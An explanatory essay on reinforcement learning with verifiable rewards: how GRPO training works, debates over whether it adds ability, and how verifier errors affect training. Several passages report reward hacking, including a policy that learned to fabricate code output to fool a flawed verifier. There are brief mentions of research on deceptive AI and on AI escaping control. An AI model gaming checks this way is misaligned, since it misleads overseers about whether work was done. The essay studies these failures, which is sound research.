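# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and the uneven growth of AI research skills

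## Verifiable rewards, and empirical and conceptual research

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a program check each answer and rewarding the model only if the answer is correct. It suits problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming, and since 2024 it has been one of the main ways AI developers improve their models' reasoning. Much of the work people want from AI, including a good deal of research, has no checkable answer. Philosophers studying what makes an action wrong, for example, cannot settle the question with a trial, as medical researchers can when they test whether a drug lowers blood pressure. If models learn mostly from what programs can check, they may become strong at running experiments and proving theorems well before they are good at research that rests on argument.

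### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but it learns only to continue text. Given a mathematics problem, it produces the kind of text that tends to follow such problems, including wrong solutions.

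Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers usually begin it by having the model imitate examples of good answers, then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers without an example to copy. Something scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from older work on reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which here are answers. At this stage, developers shape the policy almost entirely through the reward, so the source of the reward matters a great deal.

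### Reward models and verifiers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. Human raters pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second network, called the reward model, on those choices to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The reward model can score any response to any prompt without a reference answer. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant in which the preferences come from another AI.

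RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or sometimes a model that decides whether an answer is correct, usually using a reference answer, a suite of tests or a proof checker. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines RLVR as training against automatically checkable signals instead of models of human preference.

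Suppose the policy is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. It may write two pages of working, provided it puts its final answer in an agreed place. The verifier extracts that answer and compares it with 24. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the policy produces a reasoning trace and a final prediction, and only the prediction is compared with the reference. A solution with two errors that cancel out therefore earns the full reward.

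*DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, notes that the usual verifier for code is a test suite. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of dates. The verifier runs the function on lists whose correct order is already known and gives the reward if every output matches. It only catches errors that its tests cover, so if no list contains a leap-year date, a function that fails on 29 February still earns the reward.

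If the task is to write an essay on whether the French Revolution was inevitable, a program can check that the essay has at least 800 words, and some training sets include such constraints. It can't check whether the essay is any good, because there is no reference essay that a good one has to match. A reward model will still score the essay, but the score is a prediction of what raters would like.

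That prediction can be wrong, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit the errors. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy learns to write long answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Verifiers can be hacked too (a model can write code that games the tests instead of solving the problem), though an exact check on a final answer leaves much less room for it. But verifiers cover fewer tasks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that RLVR works only where something like a compiler, an equation solver or a theorem prover can check the result, which excludes creative writing and most open-ended conversation. A pass-or-fail reward also carries little information, since an answer that went wrong only in the last line gets the same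 zero as gibberish.

### Where RLVR came from

The name dates from November 2024. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, kept the objective of RLHF and replaced the reward model with a verification function. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises the average of

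$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without such a penalty, a model can get better at the rewarded task while losing other abilities.

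Lambert and colleagues assembled about 30,000 prompts from school arithmetic problems, harder competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. The verifiers were simple programs. The one for arithmetic compared the last number in the response with the correct answer. The gains were modest. In the smallest model, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the arithmetic test GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the competition test MATH, while the average over the whole evaluation suite rose from 64.4 to 64.8. In a side experiment, the team added a reward model's score to the verifier's. This made the results noisier, and the verifier alone did better on the arithmetic.

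Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards was in use before it had that name. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that did the same for mathematics alone, and two months before their paper OpenAI released o1, the model that made reinforcement learning for reasoning famous. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Accuracy kept rising as the company used more computing power for this training. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what the reward was, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, remarked at the time on how little the company had published about the training. We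 can therefore only infer that o1 learned from verifiable rewards, though the inference is a natural one given its strengths and what came next.

The Chinese company DeepSeek then published a training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on the sum of two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale training. For the finished R1, a later stage added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety and kept the rule-based ones for reasoning, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. So a model "trained with RLVR" has usually had other training as well, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of RLVR.

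### Empirical and conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods such as proof can do much to evaluate it. People have to judge whether it is right by thinking and arguing about it, with no answer to check their conclusions against. His paradigm cases are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. In everyday use, by contrast, an empirical researcher runs experiments and a conceptual researcher theorises.

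Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how it can be evaluated, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Pure mathematics isn't conceptual research either, because it can be checked even though mathematicians run few experiments. An argument about the next fifty years of politics is still conceptual, even if it includes many statistics.

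This is the more useful distinction for a question about rewards, because a verifier has no access to what inspired a result and needs a way to tell good results from bad ones during training. Timing matters for Carlsmith too. A forecast about 2050 has a true answer, but no one can use that answer to judge the forecast now. Research can also move from conceptual to empirical. Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI systems began as pure theory and became testable once models were capable enough to run the experiments on.

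His own concern is alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, which includes both empirical and conceptual work. Researchers do empirical work when they fine-tune a model on insecure code and find that it starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Trying to define an agent precisely, or to work out how an AI far more capable than today's might escape control, is largely conceptual.

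Empirical research can be hard to score. Carlsmith distinguishes "number go up" work, where success is a figure such as a model's prediction error, from normal science, where people also ask whether an experiment was worth running and what its result means. Answering those questions takes research judgement, often called taste, which no program can compute from the data. Biology and physics have still done well, which he attributes to later experiments and formal checks that keep correcting researchers' judgements. Conceptual research can also be evaluated to some extent. Analytic philosophers agree fairly well on which papers are good, even though they disagree about most of the big questions. That agreement could serve as a training signal, though a much weaker one than a proof checker's.

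### Why a task can be hard to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of merely passed or failed. Tasks that fall short do so for different reasons and need different remedies, though people tend to group them all as "hard to verify".

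Sometimes a result can be checked, but checking it is expensive. Suppose researchers suspect that ordinary pretraining makes models deceptive and want to compare several alternatives. Each alternative may need its own large training run. The experiment would give a usable answer, but nobody could afford to run it thousands of times to produce rewards.

Slow verification is a separate problem, because spending more money doesn't always speed it up. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. A laboratory could test a hundred diets at once and would still have to wait. Many questions in medical and economic research are like this, and a model that has to wait years for each reward will not learn much from them.

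A check can also be quick and affordable but noisy, so that good results often fail it and bad ones often pass. Small psychology experiments are a familiar example. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts psychology with physics, where hypotheses are easier to test and repeated work corrects mistakes more reliably. Larger samples and repetition help if the errors are random, but not if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, a laboratory test of whether a model answers honestly may be of little use in predicting what it will do when it has something to gain by lying, and repeating the test makes the result more precise but no more relevant. This second kind of error is worse for training, since a policy can learn to exploit it.

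Some tasks have no agreed standard. For example, competent people can read the same experimental results and disagree about what they imply for the safety of the next model, with no further measurement available to settle the question. People's judgements can still provide a good reward without a written rule, if those judgements are reliable. As Bowkis and colleagues observe, it is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise one easily, so their labels make a good reward. But when people's judgement is unreliable, even consensus is weak evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 made them abandon it. A reward model trained on their opinions in 1880 would have scored papers on the aether highly.

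*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a further difficulty specific to alignment research, which is that some of its tasks are unsafe to verify. The decisive test of a method for controlling a superintelligent AI would be to build one and see whether the method works, but if it failed, there might be no chance to try again.

Research can be expensive, slow or noisy and still be empirical, as long as the answer arrives before anyone has to act on it. If the answer comes too late, or there is no standard to apply, the research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, and a verifier has nothing to check an answer against. Wei expects this to shape what AI becomes good at, because the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, explains the "jagged" abilities of language models in the same way.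 He writes that models improve quickly at verifiable tasks but lag at creative and strategic ones, because progress there depends on imitation or on skills that happen to generalise.

That explanation combines three questions that could have different answers. Did the gains since 2024 concentrate in tasks with checkable answers? Do the skills a model learns on those tasks transfer to tasks with no single correct answer? Does the training itself favour empirical over conceptual research, or would conceptual research be harder for models anyway?

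## How the training loop turns checked answers into skill

An RLVR run is a short cycle of answering, checking and updating, repeated hundreds or thousands of times. The details of that cycle largely determine which skills can grow.

### One training step

Most open reasoning models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek, or a close variant of it. For each problem $x$, the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, often 8 or 16. The answers differ because there is chance in the choice of each token. The verifier $V$ gives each answer $y_i$ a reward:

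$$r_i = V(x,y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A single reward of 1 means little by itself, since every answer to an easy problem may earn it, so GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a correct answer changes the policy more when correct answers are rare.

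The algorithm then adjusts the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

which makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage. The line that cracked the problem gets the same push as a pointless detour two paragraphs earlier, and the useful line stands out only over many samples, because it turns up more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. GRPO also clips the update: once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion (typically 20%) in the favoured direction, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that step. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle starts again.

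### What the loop needs and what it ignores

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore needs problems that the policy can already solve some of the time. At a success rate of 10%, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 57% of the time. At 0.1%, that figure falls below 1%, and nearly all the computing power spent on the problem is wasted. A weak model would therefore learn almost nothing from training on famous open problems.

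The verifier also has to be fast, because the loop uses it constantly. In their experiments on self-verification, Chen and colleagues trained small models for 1,000 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 answers to each, so a single run produced 1,024,000 answers to check. A computer can compare a million pairs of numbers in almost no time, but a person who needed one minute per answer would take more than eight years of full-time work.

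Language models that act as graders fall somewhere in between. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) priced the grading of open-ended medical answers at $133.20 per thousand with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. At those prices, grading a run of 96,000 answers costs nearly $13,000 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Testing a research proposal by running the experiment can cost far more than either.

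Qualities the verifier doesn't check also have no effect on the reward. Two correct answers in the same group get the same +1.73, even if one is a clear proof and the other reaches the result after four pages of false starts. A new method gets no more reward than the textbook one. Because the developer supplies the problems, the policy is never rewarded for picking a good question, which is a large part of research judgement.

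Qualities outside the reward can still improve if they help the policy reach correct answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved this for sound reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to end in the right answer, then under GRPO it has a positive advantage on average and unsound reasoning a negative one, even though the verifier checks only the last line. But this pressure ends before all the reasoning is sound. When the team reproduced a training run, after 400 steps the policy answered most of its training problems correctly almost every time. For the typical problem among these, a second model accepted the reasoning as sound in only about 70% of the correct answers. By then the groups were all correct, so the advantages were zero and training no longer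 discouraged the remaining unsound reasoning.

Training a model to produce correct answers doesn't automatically teach it to judge them either, so developers who want that skill have to reward it directly. Chen and colleagues trained three models to solve mathematics problems, then tested how well they could tell another model's correct solutions from its wrong ones. After training, accuracy at judging rose from 45.6% to 46.0% in the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% in the middle one, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% in the largest. When the team instead rewarded the smallest model for judging its own answers, its accuracy at judging rose to 62.3%, and it solved problems slightly better than the version trained to solve them.

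### New ability or better reliability

Since the loop can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces, it may add no ability at all and merely make existing ability more dependable. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly with a measure called pass@k. A model gets $k$ attempts at each problem, and pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one attempt succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

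$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem with a 1% success rate therefore adds almost nothing to pass@1 but has a 92% chance of counting as solved under pass@256. Researchers use pass@1 to measure reliability and pass@k with a large $k$ to estimate which problems are within the model's reach at all. (To reduce noise, they usually draw $n \geq k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.)

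Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images. With few attempts the trained models won. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models (the same models before RLVR) caught up and overtook them. In one experiment the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

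| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled reliability on the test problems but reduced the number the model could solve at all by about 43. Given many attempts at the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four more. The base model already gave the trained model's answers a fairly high probability. Results were similar across six training algorithms, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with uniform rewards and needs three to six times as many samples. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did raise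 pass@k at every $k$ tested.

Training can make the policy stop solving some problems it could solve before, because probabilities have to sum to one. If the policy uses its most common approach more often, it uses the others less, including some that occasionally worked where the common one fails. A solution that appears once in 200 attempts will rarely turn up in a group of eight, so the loop seldom reinforces it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help most on these rarely solved problems.

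The paper by Yue and colleagues was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and drew several replies. Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a base model with 1,024 attempts may reach the right one through bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if the answer was right and a second model found no error in the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR then beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no gain on Minerva, a set unlike the training problems, with many physics problems and free-form answers.

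The objection is fair, but it rests on the judgements of a fairly small model, and the team checked only some of them by hand. Yue and colleagues had foreseen this concern and had themselves read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME they found sound reasoning for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, but that is too few problems to settle the matter.

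Guessing can't explain the results on code, because a program has to pass a whole suite of tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained with RLVR, beat its starting model on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the usual pattern on the same benchmark, with the starting model catching up with more attempts. Both teams included models that started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so the starting point doesn't explain the disagreement, but the training recipe might.

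Longer training is another candidate. *ProRL* (2025), cited by Wen and colleagues, trained for longer than usual and reported new reasoning patterns, but also some loss in pass@k. It suggests that earlier experiments may have stuck to one subject and stopped before the policy could really explore. More steps alone are not enough, since pass@256 in the table above kept falling throughout the run.

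*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) seems to me the most useful account because it explains how a policy can learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. Once a model gets a problem right in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. Further training on the problem can't expand the set of problems the model can solve, but it still narrows the range of approaches. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and followed the problems that its base version had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the gains weren't visible in the total.

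They then trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. GRPO would learn nothing from these, so they used a reward of −1 for each wrong answer and did not subtract the group mean, which pushes the policy away from those answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO's inability to learn from all-wrong groups therefore comes from its formula, and other forms of RLVR can avoid it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a different remedy, arguing that a curriculum (a planned progression of training problems) can extend a model's reasoning beyond its base model's.

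A sceptic can answer that the base model might still be able to solve a problem it has failed 256 times. With a success rate of one in a thousand, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and training that raised the rate to one in fifty would look like a new ability. No finite number of attempts can rule this out. Recent work on ordinary RLVR also still tends to support the sceptics. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that training changed the model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

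On this evidence, short runs of standard RLVR on small models mostly improve reliability, and better-designed training can do more than that. Because training is expensive, most published studies use models of at most 32 billion parameters. They are therefore weak evidence about the much larger runs at leading companies.

The distinction also matters less on long tasks, where greater reliability on each step looks like new ability on the whole task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step proof 12% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 82% of the time. If the proof has 200 steps, the 90% model will practically never finish it, however often it tries, while the 99% model will finish about one time in seven.

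### Gains from meaningless rewards

All these benchmark scores are harder to interpret because Qwen2.5-Math also improves substantially on mathematics tests when the rewards are random or wrong, a result that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Rulin Shao and colleagues with first showing in 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes the main variants. In one, a coin flip decides each reward. In another, correct answers get 0 and incorrect ones get 1. In a third, the policy earns the reward by matching a wrong answer it often gives.

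Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. One possible explanation is memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the improvement to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes the training as activating memorised shortcuts. Another explanation is the clipping rule. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never rise by 20%, so the limit on increases never affects it, while a token at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Even with random rewards, this can shift the policy towards what it already tends to write, which raises its scores if those tendencies are good. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied the effect on training problems that its authors believe were not in Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and likewise found that random rewards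 mainly change how varied the policy's answers are.

Formatting probably contributes too. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response, rather than in only one place, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They conclude that the gains from short RLVR runs come partly from learning to present answers in the expected form.

Correct rewards can still be useful, but a higher score after RLVR doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the verifier, especially with the Qwen2.5 models that so many of these experiments use. A careful experiment should include a run with random rewards for comparison, much as a drug trial includes a placebo.

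### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers make mistakes even in mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these mistakes and found that mathematics checkers tend to reject correct answers, while code tests tend to accept wrong ones. Answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers are correct at least 99% of the time, but on average these checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of notation (a checker may not treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal). On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one study of code tests, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs.

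Training tolerates a good deal of random error. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, regardless of what the answer looks like. A correct answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the difference that drives learning is

$$J = 1-a-b$$

With 20% errors of each kind, $J$ is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. At 50% each, the signal vanishes, as with the coin flip. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance for wrong rewards varies by model.

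Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about how much such errors matter. One, by Plesner and colleagues, is subtitled "LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards". In earlier work, some of the same researchers had added random errors to the unit tests used in code training, and error rates of up to 20% lowered reward by only about one point. The September paper replaces rule-based verifiers with language models that grade medical, legal and financial answers against lists of criteria, and these models have weaknesses of their own. Training with the cheap Gemma 4 26B as the verifier gave scores within about one point, on average, of those from the best verifier tested.

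Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when errors lead to reward hacking instead. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong. The share of answers that are correct is then $p(1-q)$, and it falls while the reward rises whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The policy is shifting towards wrong answers that the checker accepts faster than its overall acceptance rate is improving. In a simplified simulation, the outcome depended heavily on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

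They also tested a small language model on the task of replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. A policy can't learn to cause a random error, but it can learn to trigger the error in the digit task because that error is the same every time. Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer. They made the hack easy to find by putting the hint in every prompt and including examples of hacking in the model's earlier training. The errors in Plesner and colleagues' September experiments came from real judges and were not random, but the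 team did not test whether a policy could exploit them. It scored the trained policies with other language models, which may make the same mistakes as the judges.

Their own results suggest that a verifier's error rate is a poor guide to how well it works in training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally well. Gemma gave some of the best results, but when Qwen3 8B judged the training of another copy of itself, that copy ended up worse than it had started.

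Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference directly. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, and planted particular errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the policy stopped using the format. Accepting wrong answers that shared a certain feature was much more harmful. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% for clean training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the policy learned to write a scrap of code and make up the output rather than just insert the word. The verifier made few such errors at the start of training, because few answers contained the word, so an audit at that point would have found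 little wrong.

Such errors do not always ruin the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a real test suite whose gaps inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. However, harmless cases are hard to tell from harmful ones during training. Moya and colleagues proved that the verifier's own records can't distinguish them, because the records look the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. Some independent check of correctness is therefore necessary, but it can be partial. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the training accordingly, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. For the digit task, an audit only meant checking the whole sequence instead of the last two digits.

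## Where the gains fell from 2024 to 2026, and why

When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, the new model was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and code but not at every kind of writing. Besides the jump on the AIME, OpenAI published results on other tests that a program can score, for o1 and for an early version called o1-preview:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
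| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among human competitors) | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores rose 33 points in physics and fewer than 8 in biology, perhaps because physics questions more often require a long calculation, while biology questions more often require recalling a fact. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, the score rose only from 88% to a little over 90%, though it had little room to rise.

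OpenAI also asked human trainers to compare anonymised responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts with no answer key. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, lists personal writing as a category where they preferred GPT-4o. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the o1 models also spent much longer thinking before they answered.

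### Scores since then

The steepest rise came in mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, contains extremely hard problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a starting score of 2%, or 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score was 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters and had expected 32% by the end of 2026.

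Better reliability doesn't explain all of this rise. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the FrontierMath problems at least once. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an estimate from that month that the models available then could solve less than 70%. A model that scores 94% must be solving problems that its predecessors could not solve even with repeated attempts. That doesn't settle whether RLVR adds new ability, since the 2026 models may also have had better pretraining.

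Scores on coding and computer-use tasks also rose quickly. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before then. On OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025.

For longer software tasks, the usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results that predicts the chance of success from the human time $t$:

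$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success rates on individual tasks of that length can be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

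*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Verifiable rewards may have driven the acceleration, but longer thinking would explain the timing equally well, because both arrived with o1.

No comparable series seems to exist for writing or other work that people have to judge, only scattered and mostly recent measurements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that led its overall capabilities index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update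 METR published the same month, used longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

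These results show that models were still weak at judged work in late 2026, but not how fast they had been improving at it. A model could go from hopeless to nearly adequate in two years and still fall short of the standard expected of an employee at both the start and the end. We know that the gains on checkable tasks were very large, but the gains on judged tasks may have been small, or may not have been recorded.

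The training reward is the obvious explanation for the pattern, but at least four others could produce something similar:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training reward | Models improve at tasks with a verifier in training, even if they have no way to check their work afterwards |
| Checking at run time | The same model does much worse on a task if it can't run tests while it works |
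| Decomposition | Models do well on tasks that a large team could finish in small pieces, and badly on checkable tasks that someone has to grasp as a whole |
| Measurement | Judged work has improved about as much, and regular grading by people would show it |
| Developers' choices and data | Equally checkable skills improve at different rates, depending on what each company trains and has data for |

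They can all be partly true, so the useful question is how much each one contributes.

### Checks that the model can run itself

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) that easy checking helps models with software tasks both during training and afterwards. A company can use the check as a reward in training and as a measure for choosing between training methods. The finished model can then use the same kind of check on its own work. It writes tests, runs its program, fixes what fails and repeats this for hours or days. Bad decisions along the way rarely ruin the work, because the tests expose them. On tasks that are harder to check, models often make fairly silly mistakes and don't notice them.

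He ranks tasks in three levels:

1. Software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, for the model as well as for the trainer.
2. Tasks that the trainer can readily check but the model can't easily check itself.
3. Tasks that are harder to check for everyone.

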